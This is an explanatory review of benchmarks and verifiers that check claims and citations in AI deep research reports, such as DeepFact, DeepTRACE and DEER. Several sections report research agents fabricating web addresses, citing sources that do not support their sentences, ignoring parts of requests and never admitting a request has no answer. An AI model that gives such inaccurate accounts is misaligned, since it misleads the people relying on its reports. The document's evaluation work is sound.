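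Cheng and colleagues compared the new judges with human ratings of 320 answers. The published scores imply these counts.

| Judge | Ungrounded answers caught | Grounded answers wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 of 68 | 42 of 252 |
| GPT-5 | 46 of 68 | 69 of 252 |

More than half of each judge's rejections were wrong, according to the human ratings. The leaderboard averages the two judges' verdicts. If the judges' error rates were the same for every model, a model would score about 78% with all its answers grounded and about 42% with none grounded. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2% would then be close to the maximum.

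The error rates can't be exactly the same for every model, since OpenAI's o3 scored only 36.2%, though the penalty for unhelpful answers may partly explain its low score. The human ratings may also be too lenient, as Zhang and colleagues found elsewhere, in which case some of the apparent false alarms are real errors. The scores are better for comparing models than for estimating how often any of them departs from its source, and small differences between models mean little.

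## Checking the claims in AI research reports

A checker can compare a summary with the text it summarises. A deep research report is harder to check because it may draw on dozens of papers and web pages, and some of its conclusions appear in none of them. A claim can also match its cited source and still be wrong, because the source may be outdated or disputed. *DeepFact* therefore tests how well people and programs can judge a report's claims against the scientific literature as a whole.

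### Why report claims are hard to check

One report on second-language learners stated that hope and enjoyment correlated with higher engagement (0.798), while anxiety reduced participation. The sentence credits this to "the study", so a checker has to work out from the surrounding text which study that is. The claim is wrong because the paper measured "achievement emotions" as a single quantity and never separated positive emotions from negative ones. A checker that only looks for the number would probably still accept the claim, since 0.798 does appear in the paper.

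Other claims can't be confirmed from a single page. A report on construction scheduling described reinforcement learning, which trains programs by trial and error, as the most promising approach for changing conditions. To check this, the expert had to consult recent surveys of the whole field. The surveys described the approach as promising but contained few direct comparisons with its rivals, so the expert labelled the claim inconclusive.

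A difficult claim can take hours to check, and expertise is narrow. In a pilot, researchers who worked on one branch of language modelling were slower and made more mistakes when checking a report on a neighbouring branch.

### Experts working alone

For its main study, *DeepFact* recruited PhD students in five fields, from control theory to public health. Each student had a first-author publication in the area and wrote six research questions about it. Three AI systems, from OpenAI, Google and an open-source project, wrote reports answering the questions. Each student then chose the three reports they felt most confident checking, one from each system. The test set has 15 reports, which implies that only five students took part.

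The team sampled about 40 claims per report, favouring those central to the argument or flagged by an automatic checker. The 621 test claims included 143 hidden ones with known answers. The team made 120 of these false by altering real sentences, for example by swapping the papers credited with two different findings or changing one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. The other 23 were true claims, narrow enough for the team to confirm against a citation. The experts knew that the batch contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

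Working alone, the experts judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8%). Because 120 of the claims were false, this score mostly measures how well they caught planted errors. Calling every claim false would have scored 84%, although the experts didn't know the mix and so had no reason to do this. They caught 64 of the planted errors if they judged all 23 true claims correctly, and 87 if they got all of those wrong, so their recall was between 53% and 73%. The set had too few true claims to show much about how often experts reject sound ones.

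The experts then reviewed the claims three more times, each time with an AI agent's verdicts and arguments in front of them. They knew the agent could be wrong. The published percentages correspond to these counts for the first of the three rounds.

| Who was right beforehand | Claims | Expert right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and agent | 64 | 64 |
| Agent only | 40 | 32 |
| Expert only | 23 | 19 |
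| Neither | 16 | 0 |

The experts finished this round with 115 correct answers (80.4%), more than they or the agent (104) had got right alone. With stronger agents, their accuracy rose to about 86% in the next round and 90.9% in the last. Some of the gain may have come from the extra time they had when they returned to the same claims. But in the first round they corrected none of their answers on the 16 claims that the agent had also got wrong, so the agent's arguments probably mattered more than the time.

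### An answer key that changes

If experts make this many mistakes, a fixed set of expert labels will penalise a verifier for being right. *DeepFact* proposes a procedure called Audit-then-Score, which lets a verifier dispute the labels before it receives a score:

1. The new verifier, called the challenger, judges every claim in the benchmark.
2. Where its verdict differs from the current label, it submits its own verdict with evidence.
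3. An auditor, either an expert or another agent, compares this argument with the one behind the current label and accepts the change only if the new argument is stronger.
4. The accepted changes produce a new version of the benchmark, and the challenger's score comes from that version.

The result is DeepFact-Bench, which contains 944 claims from 20 reports. Of these, 323 computer science claims form a validation set. Each label comes with a written justification that later verifiers can challenge. The work took more than 400 hours. About two-thirds of the experts' effort went into the first pass, before any auditing. The number of test claims that needed their attention then fell from 621 to 361, then 247, and finally 182.

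The benchmark could drift toward the biases of the agents that revise it. If the challenger makes the same error as the current label, the error is never audited. A persuasive but wrong argument can also change a correct label, as happened with four of the hidden claims in the first round. The team plans to have experts re-audit the benchmark whenever accumulated changes exceed 5% of the labels, and to keep measuring accuracy on the hidden claims. Because 84% of the hidden claims are false, the accuracy check would quickly expose a benchmark that had become too lenient, but one that had become too strict could still score well.

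Drift may already affect the published results. The team's own verifier, DeepFact-Eval, was the challenger in the last two rounds, running on GPT-4.1 and then GPT-5, and the team later scored it on the labels those rounds produced. Other verifiers, such as SAFE and GPT-Researcher, could not dispute any labels because none did better than DeepFact-Eval on the hidden claims. The experts decided every dispute, which limits DeepFact-Eval's advantage but doesn't remove it.

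### How the verifiers compare

The team tested VeriScore and SAFE, which use search snippets to judge claims, and FIRE, which keeps searching until its model is confident. It also adapted two general research agents, GPT-Researcher and SmolAgents, to verify claims. All five used GPT-4.1, so differences between models don't explain the results.

Each verdict applied to a whole sentence, and both contradicted and inconclusive claims counted as unsupported. Of the 501 test claims that the team had not deliberately falsified, 27% were unsupported. With the 120 planted errors included, the test set had about 255 unsupported claims and 366 supported ones. A program that accepted every claim would be right about 60% of the time. This baseline, calculated from the published counts rather than reported in the paper, is higher than the accuracy of all three older checkers.

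Accuracy alone hides what kind of mistakes each verifier makes. Let *s* be the share of claims that are supported, *R* the share of supported claims that the verifier accepts, and *P* the share of accepted claims that are supported. Then

share of unsupported claims accepted = *sR*(1 − *P*) / (*P*(1 − *s*)).

In the table, accuracy and the false positive rate come from the published scores. Recall and balanced accuracy are estimates from this formula with *s* = 0.6, and recall could be off by about four points.

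| Verifier | Accuracy | Recall (unsupported claims caught) | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | About 60% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 78% | 63% | 58% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 81% | 59% | 61% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 61% | 42% | 60% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 26% | 1% | 62% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 78% | 12% | 83% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 81% | 8% | 86% |

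SAFE and VeriScore catch most of the unsupported claims, but they also reject well over half of the supported ones. The evidence for a report's claims is often deep inside a paper and missing from the search snippets, so the checker labels the claims "unsupported". The scoring rule makes this worse by rejecting a whole sentence if any atomic claim in it is rejected.

GPT-Researcher makes the opposite error. It accepts almost every supported claim but also about three-quarters of the unsupported ones, often because it finds sources on the same topic that don't establish the specific point. Its accuracy is 13 points higher than SAFE's, but their balanced accuracy is nearly the same.

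*DeepFact* says that research agents in general accept claims too readily, but the evidence comes mainly from GPT-Researcher. SmolAgents was 68.8% accurate, and its published precision and recall fit the other figures only if they refer to unsupported claims. In that case, it caught 87% of the unsupported claims but wrongly flagged more than 40% of the supported ones, so it was too strict.

### How DeepFact-Eval checks a claim

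DeepFact-Eval looks for relevant documents first and then questions each one about the details. For the claim about emotions and engagement, it would proceed roughly as follows:

1. It reads the whole report to establish which study the sentence refers to and what "engagement" means there.
2. It writes up to five search queries, for example on the study itself and on related research into emotions and engagement.
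3. It retrieves documents through Google, and a cheaper model summarises them.
4. It asks each document specific questions that the summary may not answer, such as whether the study measured positive and negative emotions separately.
5. It gives a verdict with reasons, or searches once more if the evidence is still too thin.

Step 4 addresses the weakness of both kinds of rival method, whose snippets or summaries often omit the detail needed to judge a claim. More searching alone did not help. A deeper search setting raised GPT-Researcher's cost from $0.18 to $0.28 per claim, while its accuracy fell slightly, from 69.1% to 68.3%. Accuracy also depends on the underlying model. DeepFact-Eval reached 81.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.5% with Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model.

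Some of DeepFact-Eval's remaining errors concern minor details. One report listed Natural Questions among several "multi-hop" test sets, whose questions require combining facts from different places. DeepFact-Eval confirmed that the research agent under discussion had used all the sets, but it missed that most questions in Natural Questions ask for single facts. Another report said that researchers had proposed training special models to evaluate long texts. DeepFact-Eval accepted this claim after finding a paper that described an earlier study in the same way, but the paper was wrong because the earlier study had trained no such model.

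The team also ran DeepFact-Eval on SciFact, an older collection of scientific claims, where it disagreed with 29 of 188 labels. In 12 of these cases, the supplied abstract did not justify the label. For example, one label marked as true the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer, but the abstract reported this only for common variants of the gene. Experts could settle ten of the other 17 disagreements, and they agreed with DeepFact-Eval on four. *DeepFact* estimates from this that DeepFact-Eval's real accuracy was 94.7% rather than 84.6%. However, nobody rechecked the 159 claims on which DeepFact-Eval and the label agreed, so any error they shared still counts as correct.

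### The cost of checking one report

DeepFact-Eval processes about 517,000 input tokens per claim, which costs $1.16. A report with 300 claims would cost $348 to check. A cheaper version checks related claims together and shares the evidence among them. With groups of ten claims, the cost falls to $0.21 per claim, or $63 for the report, but accuracy falls from 83.4% to 76.3%.

Checking claims in groups loses accuracy mostly because recall drops to about 59%. Suppose 30 of the 300 claims are unsupported. Checking them one at a time would catch about 23 of the 30 and raise 32 false alarms, while checking in groups would catch about 18 and raise 30. Checking one at a time costs $285 more and catches five or six more errors, or roughly $50 per extra error. That price is worth paying for a clinical guideline but not for a background memo. A compromise is to check everything in groups and then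 recheck the 48 flagged claims one at a time, for about $119 in total. This would clear many of the false alarms but could not recover the 12 errors that the first pass missed.

These prices are from December 2025 and cover only the models' tokens, not search fees. *VEX-Bench* (2026), which measures how hard it is to check misinformation written by language models, assumes $0.025 per search. At that price, DeepFact-Eval's maximum of ten searches per claim could add as much as $75 to the cost of checking the 300-claim report. In *VEX-Bench*, searches made up about two-thirds of the cost of checking, and an article that cost 0.1 cents to generate could cost more than 20 cents to check.

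Human checkers are still far more expensive. Experts spent 400 hours on DeepFact-Bench, or about 25 minutes per claim across all the rounds. They were paid roughly $30 an hour, so checking a 300-claim report the same way would cost about $3,800.

Finding no errors in a sample of claims is less reassuring when the report is long. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) studied reviewers who check a few claims and then approve or reject the whole text. Adding sound claims while keeping the number of false ones fixed made approval more likely and less informative. For example, if a text of 100 claims contains ten false ones, a random check of 20 has about a 10% chance of finding none of them. If the text has 300 claims and still ten false ones, the chance is about 50%. When reviewers can check only a few claims, it is better to choose those the conclusion depends on, as *DeepFact*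 did in its sampling.

### Later verifiers and newer models

GPT-5 is the newest model tested in *DeepFact*, and several stronger models have appeared since. Those models have been tested on other material, so their results are only indirect evidence of how well they would check a research report.

*EAVer*, which trains a model to manage its own searches, reached a macro-F1 of 74.1 with an 8-billion-parameter model on a benchmark of general long answers. Claude Opus 4.8, a much larger model, scored 72.2 without search. Training reduced the share of unsupported claims that the small model accepted from 90% to 36%, but a reader would still see no warning on more than a third of them. Claude Opus 4.8 with search might do considerably better than either of these results.

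Newer models have also improved at reading figures, where a paper often presents its main evidence. *SciTrue* (2026), a system for checking scientific claims against figures and tables, found that the gap in performance between the two was only 1.8 points for Claude Fable 5 and 2.5 for GPT-5.5, compared with 14.4 for Qwen3-VL-30B, a smaller open model. Text-based verifiers like DeepFact-Eval could miss the evidence in figures entirely.

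Snippet checkers tend to treat missing evidence as a failure, which different instructions may help correct. The verifier in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark that compares research reports, must give separate verdicts on whether the original citation supports a claim and whether all the available evidence does. It can also label the material insufficient, and its instructions forbid treating a page it failed to obtain as a contradiction.

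### Errors before the report is written

A finished report seldom shows where a mistake in it began. Research agents work in loops of planning a step, searching, and summarising the results. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs these loops from the records that the agents display to users. It compares each claim with the documents the agent had retrieved, and each planned step with the user's request and with earlier errors.

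The test used 100 difficult requests. Seventy-five had produced the most hallucinations in two other agents, and the researchers had edited the remaining 25 so that no correct answer existed. The rates are therefore higher than an ordinary user would encounter.

| Agent | Claims that no retrieved document supports | Claims credited to the wrong document | Parts of the request ignored | Steps built on an earlier error |
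|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 18.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 18.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | Not visible | Not visible |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 28.5% | 0.9% |

Between 22% and 32% of the claims had one of the first two faults, including claims in intermediate summaries that may never reach the report. A checker who sees only the final text would also find it hard to notice that the agent ignored part of a request, because every sentence in the report can be true. For example, if a user asks for full-time jobs and the agent searches for all jobs, the report can describe each job accurately but cover the wrong set of jobs.

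The 25 impossible requests tested whether the agents would admit that there was no answer. Gemini never did, OpenAI's agent did for seven, and Salesforce's did for 20. But Salesforce's agent also failed to answer any of the 25 comparable requests that had an answer.

Zhan and colleagues report that early errors cascade. They linked errors that seemed to follow from one another and found that in Gemini and OpenAI's agent, more than 57% of the earlier errors in these links fell in the first third of the process. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if two errors occur at random points, the earlier one falls in the first third 56% of the time (1 − (2/3)²). In the paper's table, fewer than 2% of planned steps rested on an earlier error. Cascades clearly happen, but these figures don't show that they cause most errors.

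The automatic checker used for the claim figures was 95.2% accurate on FEVER, a collection of simple claims based on Wikipedia, and 87.3% accurate on a collection of scientific claims. It may do worse on a research agent's long records. Two people reviewed 20 such records, containing about 8,800 items, but the researchers used the results to improve the checker, so the review was not an independent test.

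### Tracing an error to its origin

Many systems divide the work among several agents, which makes the origin of an error harder to find. In AI-Q, an open system from Nvidia, searchers collect material, researchers turn it into notes, and an orchestrator writes the report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) start with a faulty sentence in the report and compare it only with the material the orchestrator received. If the sentence matches that material and has the right citations, they repeat the comparison for the note it came from. They stop when they reach the agent that introduced the error or an original document. Each comparison involves a limited amount of text, whereas checking the sentence against every source could involve hundreds of documents.

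In AI-Q, 84.7% of the traced errors began with the orchestrator. About 30% of these were hallucinations, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. Yet when the team sampled each agent's work separately, 71% of the sentences in the researcher agents' notes were faulty, compared with 31% of the orchestrator's. Many of the faulty notes presumably never reached the report. The tracing method also works backward from the report and stops at the first fault, so it attributes an error to the orchestrator even if the researcher agent's note was faulty too.

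The sampling shows more clearly where errors are introduced. Agents that summarised or quoted one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of cases, across three systems. AI-Q's searcher summaries, which covered several documents at once, were faulty 62% of the time. Checking the intermediate notes that combine sources may therefore be more productive than checking the quotations they are based on. The method's verdicts are only moderately reliable, since they matched human annotators' labels on 76% of 50 sentences.

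Agents that run their own experiments make a related error. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers by nine AI research agents and found that most unsupported numbers were real results attached to the wrong experiment, measure or run. A program that only checks whether a number appears anywhere in the agent's files accepts nearly all of these misattributed numbers. A stricter program tried to trace each number to the specific result it was supposed to describe, and the claims it certified were usually sound. But most of the claims it could not certify were traceable too, so a failed trace is a reason to check further, not proof of an error.

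### Reasoning between claims

A report can cite accurate facts and still draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. *ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a report's reasoning separately from the truth of its claims, using eight criteria grouped by what a reader should be able to do.

| The reader should be able to | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Trace the argument | A clear answer to the question; sections that contribute to it; no contradictions |
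| Follow the text | New ideas explained before use; explicit links between neighbouring points |
| Verify the conclusions | Enough relevant evidence; stated reasons why the evidence leads to the conclusion; limits and counterarguments |

One report divided Chinese households into nine social strata. It gave 1% of households to the second stratum, 10% to the third, 45% to the fourth and 25% to the last four together. It put the fifth at 80 million households, which is 25% of the total implied by its other figures. Each figure looks plausible alone, but these shares add up to 106% before counting the first stratum.

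Another report, on laboratory devices that break open cells, said that government policy had increased demand. It named no policy and did not explain how one would lead laboratories to buy the devices.

To build the benchmark, three trained annotators compared pairs of reports on the same question. Two annotators chose the same verdict 70% of the time without written criteria, and 82% of the time with questions and examples tailored to each pair of reports. They agreed least about internal contradictions, with a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People evidently find it hard to spot a conflict between distant parts of a report, even when told to look for one.

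Language models matched the annotators' majority less often. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the same report when the two were shown in the opposite order. On the three sets of questions, GPT-5 agreed with the annotators on 63%, 72% and 70% of pairs. LogicJudge, a smaller model that Zhao and colleagues trained for the task, reached 75%, 75% and 73%. The first set has only 102 pairs, and LogicJudge beat the next best model there, Qwen3-Max, by a single pair. Such scores can help a developer choose between two systems, but an editor can't use them to find which inference in a report has failed.

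The researchers also altered reports to see what would mislead the judges. Making a report longer without improving its logic misled them most consistently. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, was more likely than several other judges to prefer a report after the researchers had removed the link between its evidence and conclusion. The researchers suspect that o3 supplied the missing step itself. A human expert on the subject could easily do the same.

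## Checking whether cited sources support the text

Checking a report's own citations is a narrower task than searching the wider literature, because each citation links to the page where the evidence should be. Even if the link opens a real page on the right subject, the page may not mention the cited fact, or it may state the fact and be wrong.

### Five questions about one citation

Suppose a report states that sick leave at a company fell by 40% after the company introduced a four-day week, and links to a newspaper article.

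| Question | How to check | Answer in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Does the work exist? | Look for the title in a catalogue or on the publisher's site | Yes, the newspaper published the article |
| Does the link open? | Request the page | Yes |
| Is the source relevant? | Compare its subject with the sentence | Yes, it is about the company's four-day week |
| Does it support this sentence? | Look for the specific fact | Yes, it gives the figure of 40% |
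| Is the source itself right? | Trace the fact to the original evidence | No, the company's records show a fall from 5.0 to 4.8 days per employee, or 4% |

The journalist misplaced a decimal point. The sentence matches its source but is false, so a checker that stops after the fourth question will approve it. In one real case, DeepFact-Eval made this mistake by relying on a paper that misdescribed an earlier study.

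Whether a cited work exists is a separate question from whether its address leads to it. A real article can move or sit behind a paywall, and a working address can lead to something else. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for checking scientific references, looks for works on publishers' pages and in bibliographic databases. Under its instructions, titles can match more loosely for blogs, documentation and news articles, but a reference fails if its title doesn't meaningfully appear on the page.

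Tests of whether a cited source supports the text often assume that the source exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3–13% of cited web addresses are fabricated and warns that citation support scores overestimate reliability when they rely on this assumption. Suppose 10 of 100 cited addresses do not exist, and 72 of the other 90 lead to pages that support their sentences. A test that leaves out the nonexistent addresses gives a score of 80% (72 of 90), but a reader can confirm only 72% of the citations.

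*CompareDR* describes a case in which a cited source was relevant but did not support the text. A report by Gemini on removing alcohol from wine described a spinning cone column, gave its operating temperatures and said that the column recovered all the aroma. The cited study is also about removing alcohol from wine, but it describes a different technology, GoLo, which has no moving parts and runs under different conditions.

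Few tests cover the fifth question. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, no current benchmark checks the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to the reliability of the source. Some benchmarks rate sources by type, for example by treating journals and official statistics as more reliable than personal blogs. These ratings would not catch the misplaced decimal point, because a reputable newspaper can print a wrong number.

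### Matrices of citations and support

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) checks whether each source supports each statement in an answer, even where the statement doesn't cite that source. A language model first splits the answer into statements, and one matrix records which sources each statement cites. GPT-5 then reads the text of each source and judges whether it supports each statement. A second matrix records these judgments.

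In this invented example, an answer about a city's buses has four statements and three sources, A, B and C. The first three columns of numbers are the citation matrix and the last three are the support matrix.

| Statement | Cites A | Cites B | Cites C | A supports | B supports | C supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The city bought 60 electric buses | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2. They cost 15% less to run than diesel buses | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
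| 3. Complaints about noise fell by half | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. The last diesel bus will go in 2030 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If *M*ᵢⱼ is the entry for statement *i* and source *j* in the citation matrix, and *F*ᵢⱼ is the matching entry in the support matrix, then

citation accuracy = Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*F*ᵢⱼ / Σ *M*ᵢⱼ.

The answer contains five citations. Only two of them, from statement 1 to source A and from statement 2 to source B, have a 1 in both matrices, so citation accuracy is 2/5, or 40%.

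Statements 3 and 4 both have a wrong citation but need different corrections. No source supports statement 3, so an editor has to research or delete it. Source C supports statement 4, so the editor only has to change the citation. A checker that compares each statement only with its cited source can't tell these cases apart.

The two matrices supply five of the framework's eight measures, and the other three describe the answer's text.

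| Measure | What it counts | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided answer | Answers to debate questions that argue only one side | Not applicable |
| Overconfident answer | One-sided answers written in the most confident tone | Not applicable |
| Relevant statements | Statements that address the question | 4 of 4 |
| Uncited sources | Listed sources that no statement cites | 0 of 3 |
| Unsupported statements | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | 1 of 4 |
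| Source necessity | Sources needed to cover every supported statement | 2 of 3 (B and C) |
| Citation accuracy | Citations whose source supports the statement | 2 of 5 |
| Citation thoroughness | Supporting pairs that the answer actually cites | 2 of 4 |

### What the matrices showed

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked nine public systems 303 questions, 168 on debated issues and 135 from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. Their published results are as of August 27, 2025. Three ordinary AI search engines had citation accuracy of 40% to 68%. The table gives averages for the deep research agents.

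| Agent | Sources listed | Statements | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18 | 142 | 12.5% | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| YouChat | 57 | 53 | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.5% |
| Copilot | 4 | 37 | 90.2% | 62.1% | 13.2% |
| Perplexity | 8 | 30 | 97.5% | 58.0% | 9.1% |
| Gemini | 33 | 24 | 53.6% | 50.3% | 27.1% |

Agents that listed more sources did not have better-supported statements. YouChat listed three times as many sources as GPT-5 but left two-thirds of them uncited, and its share of unsupported statements was six times as high. However, the cause can't be determined from five agents that differ in many other ways.

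Some of the figures may also be unreliable. Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the paper's table but 40.3% in its text. GPT-5 scored exactly 87.5% on three different measures, which may be a copying error. Perplexity's answers contained about six citations each, and more than half of these were accurate, yet almost none of the relevant statements had support. These results are consistent only if many of the accurate citations were for statements the audit classed as irrelevant.

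Long answers also make the support matrix very large. An average YouChat answer, with 53 statements and 57 sources, needs about 3,000 judgments, so 303 of them would need about 900,000. The paper reports only about 80,000, so either the team didn't fill the larger matrices completely or that number covers only the shorter answers.

A long list of sources gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose the judge wrongly finds support in 2% of the cases where a source doesn't support a statement, and that these errors are independent. It would then find support for an invented statement in at least one of four sources 8% of the time, and in at least one of 57 sources 68% of the time. The measured share of unsupported statements could therefore be too low for agents that list many sources.

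### Working links without the cited fact

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, score citations separately on accessibility, relevance and support. They connected 14 models to a research agent with web search and gave it questions from two existing collections. A program that used no language model extracted each citation and the sentences it belonged to. The team fetched the cited page and had a model judge whether it was on the right topic and whether it supported the claims in those sentences. A citation failed the support test if the page contradicted the claims, omitted them or left the matter uncertain.

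| Model | Links that opened | Relevant sources | Supported facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

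The commercial models' citations almost always link to a working page on the right subject. However, the pages GPT-5.4 cites support the sentence they are cited for less than half the time. The table doesn't include the newest models, which may do better.

The paper lists 130 questions, but each model's results may rest on only 30, because the published success rates (the shares of questions that produced a validly cited report) are all multiples of one-thirtieth. The support scores could also be too low. The relevance judge saw only the first 5,000 characters of a page, or roughly 800 words. If the support judge used the same extract, it would have missed any fact further down.

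In a second experiment, the team limited how many times the agent could use its search tools.

| Maximum tool calls | Supported facts, GPT-5.4 | Supported facts, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support from the cited sources fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Claude Opus 4.6, although at least 92% of the links opened and at least 92% of the sources were relevant throughout. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, in which a model that has to combine more pages cites the wrong page for more facts.

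GPT-5.4's decline is too large to dismiss, but Claude's is less certain because its published percentages could come from samples as small as 39 citations at ten calls and 19 at 150 calls. More searching may also lead to longer paragraphs and more specific claims, which are harder to support, so an agent that searches only twice may score well because it attempts so little.

### Sentences without a citation of their own

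Writers often put one citation at the end of a paragraph to cover everything before it. The program in *Cited but Not Verified* follows this convention and applies such a citation to all the preceding uncited sentences in the passage. Suppose a paragraph has four sentences and one citation at the end, and the source supports only the last two sentences. A program that applies the citation to the whole paragraph would count it as correct for half the sentences, while one that applies it only to the last sentence would count it as fully correct. The choice of rule can therefore change a model's score as much as a real improvement would.

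Benchmarks differ even more in how they handle sentences with no citation nearby. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares several of them. DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks, ignores uncited sentences, while ResearcherBench treats them as ungrounded. ReportBench checks them against the web, and DeepScholar-Bench looks for citations within a fixed distance of them.

DEER itself, which tests reports on 50 expert-level tasks, has a language model sort every claim into one of six types.

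| Type | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A. Has its own citation | A cited efficiency figure for solar cells | Check against the source |
| B. Inherits a citation from the same section | "This improvement" comes from the layered structure | Check against the inherited source |
| C. Inherits a citation from an earlier section | "These findings" confirm earlier studies | Check against the inherited source |
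| D. Repeats the report's own content | A sentence in the conclusion about what the report covered | No check |
| E. Needs no citation | Photosynthesis turns light into chemical energy | No check |
| F. Needs a source but has none | The panels last 50 years without degrading | No check |

For types B and C, the model identifies the earlier sentences that the claim depends on. If *C*(*s*ᵢ) is the set of citations in sentence *i*, and *R*(*s*ᵢ) is the set of earlier sentences it depends on, the sources to check are

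*V*(*s*ᵢ) = *C*(*s*ᵢ) ∪ ⋃ *C*(*s*ₖ), taking the union over all *k* in *R*(*s*ᵢ).

The choice of rule can matter more than the quality of the report. Suppose a report makes 100 claims. Sixty have their own citations, and the sources support 48 of these. Another 25 inherit citations, and those sources support 15 of them. Five need no source, and ten need one but have none.

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
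|---|---|---|
| Ignore uncited claims | 48 of 60 | 80% |
| Count all uncited claims as unsupported | 48 of 100 | 48% |
| Let claims inherit citations | 63 of 85 | 74% |

The third rule, used by DEER, represents the cited material most fairly, but it leaves out the ten claims that most need attention. In DEER, both these and the five harmless claims lower a separate coverage score, which is the share of claims that a citation could verify. An invented fact with no citation is therefore never checked, although the benchmark is meant to cover the whole report.

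Tracing inherited citations is error-prone. On 131 claims of types B and C, DEER's method found the right citations with a recall of 0.74 and a precision of 0.71. Collecting every citation in a small window around the claim gave a recall of 0.80 and a precision of 0.68, and the widest window gave 0.93 and 0.56. Han and colleagues prefer DEER's method because its choices overlapped most with the human ones. The wide window may be better for a checker that accepts a claim when any of its sources supports it, because a missing source causes a false alarm, while an extra one mostly adds more checking. But an extra source can also lead the checker to credit the writer with evidence they never meant to cite. The model had already sorted all 131 claims correctly, so performance on a new report would be lower.

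Tables are another gap. Hirsch and colleagues, who traced errors through multi-agent systems, left numeric table cells followed by a citation out of their main analysis. Those cells can hold the figures readers are most likely to copy.

### Partial support and claims that need two sources

A source may confirm only part of a sentence. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework, DeepResearch-ReportEval, that scores each pair of claim and source 1 for full support, 0 for partial or ambiguous support, and −1 for no support or a contradiction. It reports the average score and the share of pairs with full support.

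The two results also reveal the rest of the distribution. The average is the share with full support minus the share with none, so

share with no support = share with full support − average score.

The first two columns of numbers below come from the paper, which tested 100 reports per system in August and September 2025. The last two follow from the formula.

| System | Average score | Full support | Partial support | No support |
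|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.49 | 71% | 7% | 22% |
| Qwen | 0.55 | 69% | 17% | 14% |
| Perplexity | 0.42 | 56% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini | 0.46 | 55% | 36% | 9% |

OpenAI's agent had the most fully supported pairs but also the most with no support. Gemini had the fewest of both. A yes-or-no judge that rejects partial support would rank OpenAI first and Gemini last, while one that accepts it would reverse their positions. An editor might reasonably prefer either, since a partly supported claim often needs a small correction, while an unsupported one needs new research.

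Claims that combine sources are harder to score. For example, a comparison of two cities' bus fleets might cite one page for each city. Fan and colleagues judge each source independently, so the claim would probably score 0 against both pages and could never count as fully supported. The support matrix in *DeepTRACE* would have a row of zeros for it. Both methods would penalise such comparisons, though a good research report should contain many of them.

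*CompareDR* avoids this problem by letting the verifier combine evidence but not supply missing premises itself. The comparison of bus fleets can then count as supported. A source that confirms only one component of a claim gets the verdict "partial". *CompareDR* judges the original citation separately, before any supplementary search, so evidence found later can't make a bad citation count as good. In the four-day week example, it could accept the newspaper citation and still reject the 40% figure after finding the company's records.

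*CompareDR* does not assign a fixed numerical value to partial support. It returns the verdict to the judge, which may then change a rating. Gemini cited the wrong source for the spinning cone column, so the judge lowered its rating on one evidence criterion from 4 to 3 out of 5. This method suits comparisons of whole reports, but it does not estimate how many of a report's citations are sound, because it checks only claims that could affect a judgment.

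### How well automatic judges agree with people

| Source | Comparison with people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | 100 judgments of support | Correlation of 0.62 |
| Onweller and colleagues | Manual review of 50–100 judgments to adjust the judge | No agreement figure |
| Fan and colleagues | Average support scores of 120 reports | Average difference of 0.29 on a scale from −1 to 1 |
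| *CompareDR* | Which of two reports has better evidence, for 80 pairs | Same choice in 58.75% of pairs |
| Han and colleagues | 100 claims with their own or inherited citations | F1 of up to 91.6% |

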